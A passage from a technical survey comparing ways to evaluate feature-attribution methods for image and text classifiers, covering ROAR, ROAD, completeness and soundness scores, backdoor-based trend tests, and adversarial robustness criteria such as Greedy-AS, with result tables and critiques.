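| MNIST, KEAR | 78.62 | 94.38 | 97.34 | 98.99 |
| MNIST, KAFT-C | 32.87 | 59.15 | 74.22 | 96.47 |
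| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT-C | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |
| STL-10, ROAR | 60.19 | 62.16 | 65.85 | 60.66 |
| STL-10, KEAR | 60.19 | 60.42 | 62.71 | 71.99 |
| STL-10, KAFT-C | 15.30 | 19.23 | 19.59 | 36.26 |

ROAR ranks every method below random, while the other two tests rank every method above random and integrated gradients first. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their tests because they expect, on theoretical grounds, that integrated gradients will beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad will beat the plain gradient. This is weak support, since an empirical test is meant to check such expectations.

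Beating a random ranking on KEAR doesn't show that the top of a ranking is more useful than the bottom. At 90% removal, ROAR leaves the bottom-ranked tenth of the features and KEAR leaves the top-ranked tenth. In the table, CIFAR-10 networks trained on SmoothGrad's bottom tenth reached 84.16% accuracy, slightly more than the 83.45% of those trained on its top tenth. With integrated gradients, the top tenth gave higher accuracy than the bottom tenth on all three datasets, though only narrowly on MNIST.

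Cai and colleagues pair KAFT-C with a version that instead removes the features with the largest absolute scores, again retraining only the final layer. With 90% removed, none of the three methods beat random in this version on CIFAR-10. The overall score is the area between the two accuracy curves across all levels of removal. They report a score of 21.50 for integrated gradients on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but only 3.31 on a Swin Transformer, where the curves for integrated gradients almost coincide with the random ones.

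They blame the method for this collapse and suggest two causes. The path from the reference to the image may run mostly through regions where the gradient is uninformative, or interacting features may cancel each other out. For example, with f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), the gradient is zero along the entire path, so both features get zero attribution even though changing either one alone changes the output. A version that adds noise along the path scored about 30 on both networks, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

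The sign issue explains only part of what Hooker and colleagues found. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, which removes the signs, raised their performance from below random to slightly above it, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad gained much more. Smoothness may be part of the reason. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10 in which smoothing one method's maps brought its score level with those of two methods whose maps were already smooth. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent blurriness bias. This may be because smooth maps remove whole blocks, while fine-grained maps remove scattered pixels that a retrained network can guess from their neighbours.

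### When the shape of the hole gives away the label

Retraining also lets a network learn from the shape of the removed region. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR erases the object. The retrained network then learns that a hole on the left means "left", so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

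To see how much a mask can reveal in practice, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. They separate the two sources of information with an identity, in which C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

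The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class. The term I(C; x′ | M) is the contribution of the pixel values, which is what the test should measure, and I(C; M) is the contribution of the mask's shape. The subtracted term can offset the shape's contribution only if the mask is hard to detect in the altered image. When every missing pixel has the same fill colour, the network can recover the mask directly from the image, so the subtracted term is zero and offsets none of the shape's contribution.

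To make the missing pixels harder to detect, they set each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations depend on one another, so they solve them together. They then add a little noise to stop a network from recognising the averages.

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and the model was retrained, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. The new fill raised the correlation to 0.61. It also made retraining almost unnecessary. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed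 first.

Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the resulting method remove and debias (ROAD). ROAD measures the accuracy of the original network, so the model tested is again the one the attribution describes. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

Agreement between tests doesn't show that either is right, because they can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports a blurriness bias in both ROAD and ROAR. The fill also restores some of the information the test removed. Directly neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so averaging an isolated pixel's neighbours will largely restore it. Cai and colleagues object that a map computed with a black reference describes the effect of replacing pixels with black, so testing it with a different fill may be unfair. But using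 a black fill would bring back the blind spot for black pixels.

In a test that keeps the top-ranked features, leakage can make a bad map look good. Suppose an attribution method marks a patch of sky in the top left corner whenever the network predicts "robin", and one in the top right corner whenever it predicts "thrush". A new network trained only on the marked patches could classify almost perfectly from their positions. The map would pass this sufficiency test because it encodes the answer, even though the sky did not affect the original network's decision. Rong and colleagues credit a similar finding to Jethani and colleagues (2021), who studied methods that train a model to produce the explanations. A network retrained for KEAR can also learn from the masks' shapes, which may account for some of KEAR's above-random accuracies.

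### Training on masked inputs

A model trained on masked inputs before the evaluation doesn't need retraining for each attribution. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes this approach, called Counterfactual Training. The paper argues that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on its random seed and its prior, meaning tendencies that don't come from the data, and that both therefore affect explanations based on that output. It doesn't claim that the training removes this influence completely.

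Language models can learn to handle masked inputs with little loss in performance. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds masked examples to the fine-tuning of RoBERTa, which had already learned to fill in hidden words during its original training. Performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical check confirmed that masked text was no longer out of distribution. If a developer deploys the fine-tuned model, the evaluation applies to the model people use. The method is less useful to an auditor who has to explain an existing model, because the results describe a different one.

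*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes an existing model with random masks and runs the removal tests on the fine-tuned model. Random masks don't depend on the attribution, so one fine-tuned model can be used to compare every method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each method and each level of removal. Random masks also contain no information about the label, so the model can't learn to infer the label from the mask during fine-tuning. The tested model is still an altered copy of the original and may rely on somewhat different features.

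The validation of F-Fidelity avoids the circularity in Cai and colleagues' argument by degrading an explainer with increasing amounts of random noise, so that the correct ranking of the versions is known in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than existing tests did. This shows that it can detect noise in an explainer, but it is harder to establish whether it can also rank two methods that go wrong in different ways.

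### Completeness and soundness

A mask can also produce a false label in a network that never trained on masks. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, used a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird to which the network gave a probability of at most 0.00001 of being a frog. Their procedure found a mask for "bird" with an insertion score of about 0.90, and a mask for "frog" with a score of about 0.71. A test based only on the predicted label would accept the "bird" mask, even though the same procedure can find a mask for "frog" that scores nearly as well.

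They therefore require a method to produce a map for every label, and they borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove false ones. (Completeness in this sense is unrelated to the property of integrated gradients with the same name.) Let f be the network's probability for label a on the full image x, and let g be the area under the insertion curve for that label's map, with grey as the fill. The scores are

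completeness: α(x, a) = min{ max(g, ε₁) / f, 1 }

soundness: β(x, a) = min{ max(f, ε₂) / g, 1 }

Completeness is low if the map fails to recover a probability that the network assigned. Soundness is low if the map produces more confidence than the full image. The small constants, 0.01 and 0.001, stop labels with negligible probabilities from dominating. A method's overall scores are the scores for its worst label on each image, averaged over images.

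In one of their examples, the network gave a photograph probabilities of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". With a weak smoothness penalty, their method got insertion scores of 0.70 and 0.29, so its completeness was perfect. But 0.29 is more than twice the probability the network gave to "desktop computer", and the method's soundness was only 0.44. A stronger penalty gave scores of 0.65 and 0.15, with completeness of 0.97 and soundness of about 0.9. A mask method by Phang and colleagues had perfect soundness on this photograph, but completeness of only 0.58.

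These are some of the average results on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, strong smoothness penalty | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gupta and colleagues, weak smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.38 | 0.69 |
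| Blob at the centre of the image | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Researchers had justified smoothness penalties mainly by saying that the masks look more natural. These results give a reason that doesn't depend on human taste, since the stronger penalty lowers completeness only a little and raises soundness a lot. It is more troubling that the blob, which is the same for every image and uses no information about the network, beats Fong and Vedaldi's masks on both scores, probably because so many photographs are centred on their subject.

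A method can also raise its soundness score by reusing one mask for every label. Phang and colleagues' method computes a mask for the predicted label and returns it for all the others, so it never searches for a mask that supports a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own method, its soundness rose sharply without lowering its completeness. They suggest also checking completeness on the labels the network did not predict, where such a method does badly.

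The test runs on the original network without retraining, but it needs a map for every label, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It also doesn't remove distribution shift. Gupta and colleagues say that trained image networks generally work well on masked inputs, but the networks can fail badly when the missing pixels are scattered at random, as Hooker and colleagues found when they measured 0.5% accuracy.

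### Changing the model or the data gradually

He et al. test attributions without removing features. Their trend tests introduce a gradual change whose course is known and check whether the attributions follow it. Two of the tests use a backdoor, a cue planted in the training data that makes the network give a label the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, the cue was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the lower right corner, and it appeared in 5% of the training images. The trained network gave the chosen label to 99.6% of images with the square and still classified 95.0% of clean images correctly.

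- The evolving-model-with-backdoor test saves copies of the network while it learns the backdoor. For each copy it records the probability of the chosen label and the share of the square that lies within the attribution's top 10% of pixels. The score is the correlation between the two series.
- The partial-trigger test keeps the finished network fixed and adds between 10% and 100% of the square to an image. It computes the same correlation.
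- The evolving-model test uses no backdoor. It saves copies during ordinary training and correlates the change in the training loss between copies with the change in the set of top-ranked features.

The removal tests had hardly separated ten methods on CIFAR-10, but three of them stood out on the average of the trend tests. Integrated gradients scored 0.62, while its SmoothGrad-Squared version and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, each scored 0.71. But the ranking depends on the task, and integrated gradients did poorly on a malicious PDF detector with binary features.

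The backdoor tests nearly have a known right answer, because the square must be driving the chosen label. But correlation ignores scale, so a map whose coverage of the square rises from 1% to 2% in step with the probability gets the same perfect score as one whose coverage rises from 0% to 100%. He and colleagues present their tests as staying within the training distribution, but half a square may be unfamiliar to a network trained on complete squares. The evolving-model test has a different weakness, because a method's attributions can stabilize as training converges and still highlight the wrong features.

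Trend tests require control over training and many saved copies of a network. They assess how a method behaves on those copies, and two of the three tests use a cue that the evaluator planted. They can help someone choose a method, but they don't show whether the method's map for one photograph is faithful to the network that classified it.

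## The smallest change that flips the decision

Every removal test needs a replacement value, and the choice of value can change which attribution method scores best. Hsieh and colleagues avoid choosing one by searching for the smallest change to a given set of features that flips the model's decision.

The test rests on two assumptions about the features that a good attribution marks as important:

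- Assumption 1: while the important features keep their values, changes to the other features have a weaker influence on the prediction.
- Assumption 2: while the other features keep their values, even small changes to the important ones can easily alter the prediction.

Let f(x) be the class the model picks for x, and let y be its choice for the original input. Robustness-S, for a set of features S, is

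ε*_S(x) = min ‖δ‖_p  such that  f(x + δ) ≠ y  and  δ_i = 0 for every i outside S

Here δ lists the change to each feature, and ‖δ‖_p measures the size of δ. The experiments use p = 2, so the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose a model with two features keeps its decision as long as 4x₁ + 3x₂ is positive, and the current input makes this sum 6. To flip the decision by changing one feature, either x₁ has to fall by 1.5 or x₂ has to fall by 2. If both can change, the smallest change that flips the decision lowers x₁ by 0.96 and x₂ by 0.72, a Euclidean distance of 1.2.

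An attribution that splits the features into S_r and S̄_r gets two scores. Robustness-S_r tests necessity and should be low, because a small change to the relevant features should be enough to flip the decision. Robustness-S̄_r tests sufficiency and should be high, because flipping the decision by changing only the irrelevant features should take a large change. In the example with K = 1, an attribution that ranks x₁ first scores 1.5 and 2, while one that ranks x₂ first scores 2 and 1.5, which is worse on both.

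Adding a feature to S can never raise Robustness-S, because every change that was allowed before is still allowed. A larger relevant set therefore tends to improve both scores, whichever features it contains, and two attributions are comparable only at the same K. Hsieh and colleagues compute the scores with 5%, 10%, and so on up to 45% of the features in S_r, and plot each score against the size of the set. The summary figure is the area under the curve. If the points are (x₀, y₀), …, (x_n, y_n), this is

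AUC = Σ_{i=1}^{n} (y_i + y_{i−1})/2 × (x_i − x_{i−1})

A good ranking has a small area for Robustness-S_r and a large one for Robustness-S̄_r.

### Black pixels that hold up a decision

The search can make a pixel brighter or darker, so the two criteria assign importance to the empty background as well as to strokes. Hsieh and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 2. Blackening one part of the white stroke makes the digit resemble a 7, and whitening certain parts of the black background makes it look more like a 0, an 8 or a 9. The decision "2" therefore depends on those background regions staying black. Dhurandhar and colleagues call such features pertinent negatives, and features like the white stroke pertinent positives.

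Pertinent negatives are common among digits. A 1 becomes a 4 or a 7 if white pixels appear to its left, and a 7 can become a 4 or a 0. A deletion test with a black reference cannot detect these regions. Whether LRP finds them depends on how the data are scaled. It misses them if black is coded as 0, but it can mark the background if the evaluator first shifts the images so that their average value is 0, which makes black negative.

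A map of S_r doesn't show whether a pixel would have to become lighter or darker. The reader can work this out for a pure black or white pixel, which can change in only one direction, but not for a grey one. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, compute one map allowing only increases in pixel values and another allowing only decreases. They subtract one map from the other, and the sign of the result shows whether adding or removing a stroke would do more to change the decision.

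### Why this class and not that one

Robustness-S counts a flip to any other class. The targeted version counts only flips to a class t that the user picks:

ε*_{S,t}(x) = min ‖δ‖_p  such that  f(x + δ) = t  and  δ_i = 0 for every i outside S

Every flip changes the prediction from y to some other class t, so Robustness-S is the smallest of the targeted values over all such t. A feature set that scores well on the untargeted test may therefore reflect only what separates the input from the nearest other class, and have little to do with what separates it from the rest.

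Choosing features by the targeted value answers the question "why y and not t?". For a 7, the explanation against 9 marks the upper left, where extra white pixels would close a loop. The explanation against 2 marks the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete a 2. For a 2, the explanation against 0 marks the tail at the right and the gap at the left. The explanation against 7 marks the lower left part of the stroke, which would have to disappear. LRP's map for the same 2 hardly changes between the two targets.

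Hsieh and colleagues selected these pictures and report no score for the targeted explanations. The pictures are persuasive because people know how a 7 differs from a 9. If the differences between classes were harder to see, as with two breeds of dog, readers would have less to check the map against.

### Searching for the smallest change

Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for neural networks, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Hsieh and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way of attacking a network, and combine it with a binary search over the size of the change. In outline, the procedure is:

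1. Choose a trial size r and start from the original input.
2. Use the gradient to take a step that makes the original class less likely to win.
3. Set the changes outside S back to zero. If the remaining change is larger than r, shrink it to size r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, up to 100 times.
5. If the class has changed, try a smaller r. If it hasn't, try a larger one.

If the attack works at size 2, fails at 1 and works at 1.5, the next trial is 1.25, and the search goes on until the interval is narrow enough.

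A successful attack at 1.5 proves that Robustness-S is at most 1.5, because the evaluator has found an altered input that flips the decision. A failed attack at 1 doesn't prove that Robustness-S is above 1, since the descent may have stalled where the gradient is nearly flat or headed towards a class that was further away. Fel and colleagues remark that such failures are not uncommon. The result is therefore an upper limit on the true value, called an attack bound. Hsieh and colleagues chose the settings that gave the tightest limit most efficiently. They considered methods that prove a lower limit but found them too slow and often too loose.

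A weak attack overestimates both criteria, which makes an explanation look worse than it is on Robustness-S_r, where smaller values are better, and better than it is on Robustness-S̄_r, where larger values are better. A high Robustness-S̄_r is therefore only as trustworthy as the attack used to compute it. Suppose the true values of Robustness-S̄_r for two maps are 1.0 and 1.2. If the attack finds changes of size 1.5 for the first and 1.3 for the second, the worse map gets the higher score.

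PGD needs gradients, so for models such as decision trees, Hsieh and colleagues point to attacks that use only the model's decisions. For text, they let the attack change the embeddings of the chosen words by any amount in any direction. The changed embeddings need not match any actual word, so the decision can flip on an input that doesn't correspond to any real text.

### What nine rankings scored

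Hsieh and colleagues tested eight ways of ranking features, plus a random order, on three datasets and averaged the results over 100 random examples from each. The models were a small convolutional network for MNIST, a pretrained ResNet for ImageNet, and a recurrent network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. For the questions, the relevant set had up to five keywords. In the table, better rankings have higher S̄_r and lower S_r.

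| Method | MNIST, S̄_r | MNIST, S_r | ImageNet, S̄_r | ImageNet, S_r | Yahoo!, S̄_r | Yahoo!, S_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 | 2.13 | 2.41 |
| Gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 | 1.86 | 3.14 |
| Expected gradients | 93.24 | 91.05 | 26.88 | 48.82 | 1.96 | 2.99 |
| Counterfactual | 69.88 | 102.81 | 27.12 | 46.10 | 1.95 | 2.96 |
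| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.14 | 104.38 | 22.29 | 58.46 | 1.74 | 4.04 |
| Learned masks | 78.58 | 176.61 | 21.56 | 158.01 | – | – |
| Random order | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 | 1.71 | 7.64 |

Hsieh and colleagues mark the horizontal axis in percentages in their conference slides. If the areas in the table use the same scale, the image curves run from 5 to 45, so dividing an area by 40 gives the average size of the smallest change found. On MNIST, where black is 0 and white is 1, the 98.01 for Greedy-AS becomes about 2.45, the size of a change that switches six pixels completely from black to white. Its 82.81 on the other criterion becomes about 2.07, or a little over four pixels, and the 193.75 for random order corresponds to about 23 pixels.

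Greedy-AS comes first in every column. Among the other methods, the plain gradient scores best on ImageNet and on the questions, though on ImageNet it leads the counterfactual method by only 0.01 on Robustness-S̄_r. Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that the gradient benefits from not assuming a reference value. A more direct reason to expect the result is that a gradient measures how strongly a tiny change to each feature affects the score, and the criteria measure the smallest change that flips the decision. For small changes these are nearly the same measurement, and PGD itself follows gradients to find a change that flips the decision.

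Three methods do worse than random order on ImageNet when the search is confined to their top-ranked pixels. SHAP scores 60.02, leave-one-out 58.46 and learned masks 158.01, against 56.11 for random order. Random order probably does better because it scatters its pixels across the whole photograph, so the search can reach some of the pixels the network is sensitive to wherever they lie. A learned mask tends to pick one smooth region, and flipping the decision from inside that region alone takes a much larger change. If that is right, the criterion gives worse scores to compact maps, which people find easiest to read. On MNIST, random order does worst, though learned masks do almost as badly.

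The two ImageNet columns also help test the assumptions. For every method, Robustness-S̄_r is lower than Robustness-S_r. With the gradient's ranking, the average smallest change found was about 0.68 for the "irrelevant" pixels and about 1.14 for the "relevant" ones, so it took a smaller change to flip the decision through the pixels ranked as unimportant. This is partly because S̄_r always held at least 55% of the pixels. Even so, a method can score best on Robustness-S̄_r when small changes to its "irrelevant" pixels still flip the decision. The criteria rank attributions against one another, but they don't establish that any of them has found all the features that matter.

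### Greedy and Greedy-AS

Hsieh and colleagues use these scores to search for the best set of features. They pose two problems. The first is to choose at most K features for S_r that make Robustness-S̄_r as high as possible, and the second is to choose at most K that make Robustness-S_r as low as possible. In the first, the explainer and the attacker are opponents, since the explainer fixes features to protect the decision and the attacker tries to flip it. In the second, they cooperate. An image with 784 pixels has far too many possible sets to check them all.

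The simplest shortcut, Greedy, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever feature improves the score most. Its weakness is that it scores each feature alone. Suppose the attacker can flip a decision with a small change to either feature A or feature B, and can use feature C to make the flip slightly easier. The table gives hypothetical values of Robustness-S̄_r for each set the explainer might hold fixed.

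| Features held fixed | Smallest flip through the rest |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 |
| A, or B | 1.0 |
| C | 1.2 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1.2 |
| A and B | 3.0 |
| A, B and C | 3.2 |

The greedy method picks C first, because fixing only one of A and B achieves nothing. If K is 2, it ends with C and either A or B, for a score of 1.2. The best pair is A and B, with a score of 3.0.

Greedy-AS, for "greedy by set aggregation score", instead judges a feature by how much it helps on average when added to random groups of other features. At each step it samples subsets T of the features not yet chosen and computes the score v(S_r ∪ T) for each. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the score from which features were in T:

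(w, c) = argmin Σ_T (w · b(T) + c − v(S_r ∪ T))²

The vector b(T) has a 1 for every feature in T and a 0 for every other feature, so each weight w_i estimates what feature i adds. Greedy-AS moves the features with the best weights into S_r and repeats the regression on the remaining features. In the experiments, it used 5,000 subsets per regression and added 5% of the features at a time.

If the regression used every subset, the weights at the first step would be Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting power. It averages a player's contribution over every group the player could join:

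β_i = 1/2^{n−1} × Σ_{T ⊆ N∖{i}} [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

where N is the set of all n players. In the example, A adds nothing to the empty group or to C, and adds 2.0 to B and to the pair B and C, so its Banzhaf value is 1.0. B has the same value by symmetry. C adds 0.2 to every group, so its value is 0.2. Greedy-AS therefore picks A or B first. Once it has one of them, the other adds 2.0 whatever else is fixed, so it picks that next and finds the best pair. The Shapley value differs in averaging over orders of arrival, which gives very small and very large groups more weight than they have in the Banzhaf value.

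To see which parts of the method matter, Hsieh and colleagues compared it with plain Greedy and with One-Step Banzhaf, which runs the regression once and ranks all the features by the result.

| Method | MNIST, S̄_r | MNIST, S_r | ImageNet, S̄_r | ImageNet, S_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| One-Step Banzhaf | 86.37 | 83.59 | 24.54 | 47.07 |
| Greedy | 83.57 | 171.56 | 21.16 | 58.45 |

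Plain Greedy does badly. On ImageNet, its Robustness-S_r is worse than random order's 56.11, even though it is designed to optimise that score. One-Step Banzhaf comes close to Greedy-AS on Robustness-S_r but falls well behind on Robustness-S̄_r. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that a single regression gives equal weight to interactions with all features, whereas repeating it concentrates on interactions with the features already chosen.

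This method takes a lot of computation because each value of v requires a separate attack. According to Fel and colleagues, a single explanation can require more than 50,000 attacks. Hsieh and colleagues report an average of 136 seconds to find the top 20% of features in an ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.024 seconds for the gradient and 112 for SHAP. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues had to reduce the number of samples for the computation to finish within hours, and they could not use the method at all on chest X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels.

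### Winning on one's own criterion

Greedy-AS ranks first on the two criteria it optimises. Kiourti and colleagues object that this is to be expected, and that using Robustness-S_r to compare methods therefore biases the comparison. They wrongly treat Robustness-S_r as a measure of explanation stability, but their objection doesn't depend on that. Hsieh and colleagues themselves say that the result "might not be surprising".

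Optimising the criteria directly doesn't guarantee a good score on them, as plain Greedy's poor scores show, so the win shows that the search works. It doesn't show that a set with a good score is a good explanation, because that depends on whether the criteria are right. This objection applies less to the comparison among the other methods, since none of them optimises the criteria directly.

A narrower version of the problem is that PGD both builds the Greedy-AS explanation and scores it, as Fel and colleagues point out. This does limited harm to Robustness-S_r, because a low score comes with an altered input that really does change the decision. It is more serious for Robustness-S̄_r. Greedy-AS looks for sets where PGD has difficulty flipping the decision by changing the remaining features. That difficulty can arise because those features have little influence or because the attack happens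 to work badly on them. The optimisation can't distinguish the two cases, so it will tend to pick some sets of the second kind, and a test that uses the same attack will then give them good scores. Scoring the explanations with a stronger and different attack would expose much of this, as would a proven lower limit on the change needed to flip the decision.

Hsieh and colleagues answer the charge of circularity mainly by testing Greedy-AS on insertion and deletion, which it doesn't optimise. With random replacement values it had the best score in five of six comparisons:

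| Test | Greedy-AS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertion (higher is better) | 270.75 | 228.64 (expected gradients) |
| MNIST, deletion (lower is better) | 94.24 | 113.21 (expected gradients) |
| ImageNet, insertion | 183.66 | 150.81 (expected gradients) |
| ImageNet, deletion | 219.52 | 143.27 (SHAP) |
| Yahoo! Answers, insertion | 0.21 | 0.20 (expected gradients) |
| Yahoo! Answers, deletion | 1.56 | 2.07 (expected gradients and leave-one-out) |

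Some of these leads are not statistically significant. On ImageNet deletion, a t-test at the 95% level found no significant difference between Greedy-AS and the gradient, integrated gradients or the counterfactual method, and Greedy-AS did significantly worse than SHAP. Even on its own criterion, Robustness-S_r, its ImageNet lead over the gradient and the counterfactual method was not significant. The tests did not include expected gradients, the strongest rival in most rows of the table.

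Greedy-AS still performs well on ImageNet when the replacement is a fixed value. It had the best deletion score at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and came second to SHAP at 0. On insertion, it came first at 0.75 and 1 and no lower than third at the other values. Nothing in its design favours one of these values, so its consistency across them is better evidence for the method than any single first place.

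Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP beat Greedy-AS by picking pixels that are easy to disrupt but not meaningful. The same worry applies to Greedy-AS, which looks for vulnerable pixels by design. They reply that the regions it picks may still be meaningful, and show maps that concentrate on a Maltese dog's face or on one of two Japanese spaniels, but convincing maps are weak evidence of faithfulness. Their suspicion also fits poorly with their own robustness scores. If SHAP's top pixels were especially vulnerable to small adversarial changes, SHAP should have a low Robustness-S_r, but it does worse than random order. The pixels could still be vulnerable to large random replacements and not to small targeted ones, but the robustness criteria don't measure that kind of vulnerability.

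When Hsieh and colleagues randomised the network's last layer, the new Greedy-AS scores had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the old ones, compared with 0.30 for the gradient, so the method depends on what the network has learned. They also asked 30 people with a computer science background to mark the keywords in 30 questions. Greedy-AS agreed best with them overall, with a mean average precision of 0.76 against 0.73 for expected gradients. Expected gradients and Anchor, a method that looks for words that are enough to fix the prediction, did better on the single top keyword. Hsieh and colleagues treat the agreement as extra evidence that Greedy-AS finds the words responsible for the prediction, provided that people can identify those words. The classifier is right on only 71% of the test questions, so there is little reason to assume that it relies on the same words as people do.

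An outside test gives a much less favourable picture. Fel and colleagues compared Greedy-AS with other methods on three datasets, including CIFAR-10. They also replaced pixels with random values, but they measured probabilities and continued until no original pixels were left. These are their results for Greedy-AS and the plain gradient:

| Dataset and method | Robustness-S_r (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
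|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Greedy-AS | 0.061 | 0.260 | 0.497 |
| MNIST, gradient | 0.071 | 0.193 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-10, Greedy-AS | 0.013 | 0.205 | 0.264 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.026 | 0.171 | 0.172 |
| ImageNet, Greedy-AS | 0.612 | 0.088 | 0.047 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 0.769 | 0.057 | 0.126 |

Greedy-AS had the best Robustness-S_r of all the methods on every dataset. But it had the worst deletion and insertion scores of nine methods on MNIST, and the worst insertion score of eleven methods on ImageNet. Hsieh and colleagues had earlier found that it had the best insertion score on both datasets.

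Several differences could account for the conflict. Fel and colleagues used other networks, sampled 1,000 subsets instead of 5,000 and added 10% of the features at a time. They ran the version of Greedy-AS that lowers Robustness-S_r, whereas insertion is closer to the version that raises Robustness-S̄_r. They were also promoting a competing method, EVA, which replaces the attacks with proven limits on the network's output. EVA did better than Greedy-AS on deletion and insertion in every comparison. But the good insertion and deletion scores were the main answer to the charge of circularity, and they were not reproduced with a different network and settings.

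Fel and colleagues also tried a variant of Greedy-AS that keeps the greedy procedure and the attacks but optimises how confidently an attack within a fixed distance can make the network predict another class. Its Robustness-S_r on ImageNet was 0.752, much closer to the gradient's 0.769 than to Greedy-AS's 0.612. On CIFAR-10 the variant scored 0.024 and Greedy-AS 0.013, while on MNIST they were almost equal. On the larger images, most of Greedy-AS's advantage seems to come from optimising the quantity that the test measures.

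They also prove which feature sets achieve the best possible score. Let δ* be the smallest change that flips the decision when every feature is free to vary, and let u be the set of features it alters. Any set that contains u permits δ*, so its robustness equals ‖δ*‖, and no set can have a lower robustness because δ* is the smallest change that flips the decision. When K is at least the size of u, a perfect score on Robustness-S_r therefore means having found the features altered in the nearest adversarial example. The score cannot establish whether those features explain the decision.

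### Do the criteria bound insertion and deletion?

Hsieh and colleagues argue that good insertion and deletion scores should follow from good robustness scores. They write that optimising the two robustness criteria can roughly be seen as optimising a lower bound on insertion and deletion. An adversarial change is the worst possible change, so if adversarial changes to the irrelevant features don't flip the decision, removing those features shouldn't flip it either.

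The step from one to the other is valid only if the removal is small. If Robustness-S̄_r is 2.45, about the average for Greedy-AS on MNIST, no change to S̄_r smaller than 2.45 flips the decision, but a larger one might. Replacing a fully black or fully white pixel with a random value between 0 and 1 gives an average squared change of 1/3. Removing 95% of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit this way therefore produces a change of about √(745/3), or nearly 16, which is more than six times 2.45. With only 5% of the pixels held fixed, Robustness-S̄_r should be even lower than 2.45, because it rises with K.

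With a black reference the gap can close, because removing black background changes nothing. If S̄_r contains five white pixels and the rest are black, removing it changes the input by √5 ≈ 2.24, so a true robustness of 2.45 guarantees that the label stays the same. With seven white pixels, the change exceeds 2.45 and the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also covers only the label, while insertion measures the score, which can fall a long way before the label changes. It also requires the true robustness, but PGD gives only an upper bound, which may be higher.

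For deletion, even a valid bound would not help. Suppose we could compute the lowest score that any change to S_r can produce, allowing changes as large as the removal. Removing S_r is one such change, so the deletion score can't be lower than this minimum. But a good explanation needs a low deletion score, and lowering the minimum doesn't guarantee one. A network may flip its decision under one carefully chosen change to S_r but keep it when the pixels turn black or random. Raising a lower bound does help with insertion, where a high score is good, because the score can't fall below the bound.

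If removing S_r flips the decision, the removal is itself a successful perturbation, so its size is always an upper limit on Robustness-S_r. Likewise, if removing everything except S_r flips the decision, the size of that removal is an upper limit on Robustness-S̄_r. These limits are usually loose, but they take little extra computation and can reveal a failed attack. If the PGD estimate is larger than the size of the corresponding removal, the attack has missed a smaller perturbation that flips the decision.

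## What the robustness criteria reward in simple models

For a deep network, an attack gives only an upper limit on Robustness-S. In some simple models, a short calculation gives the exact value, so we can see which features score well and why. The derivations and examples below are original unless credited to a source.

### Linear models

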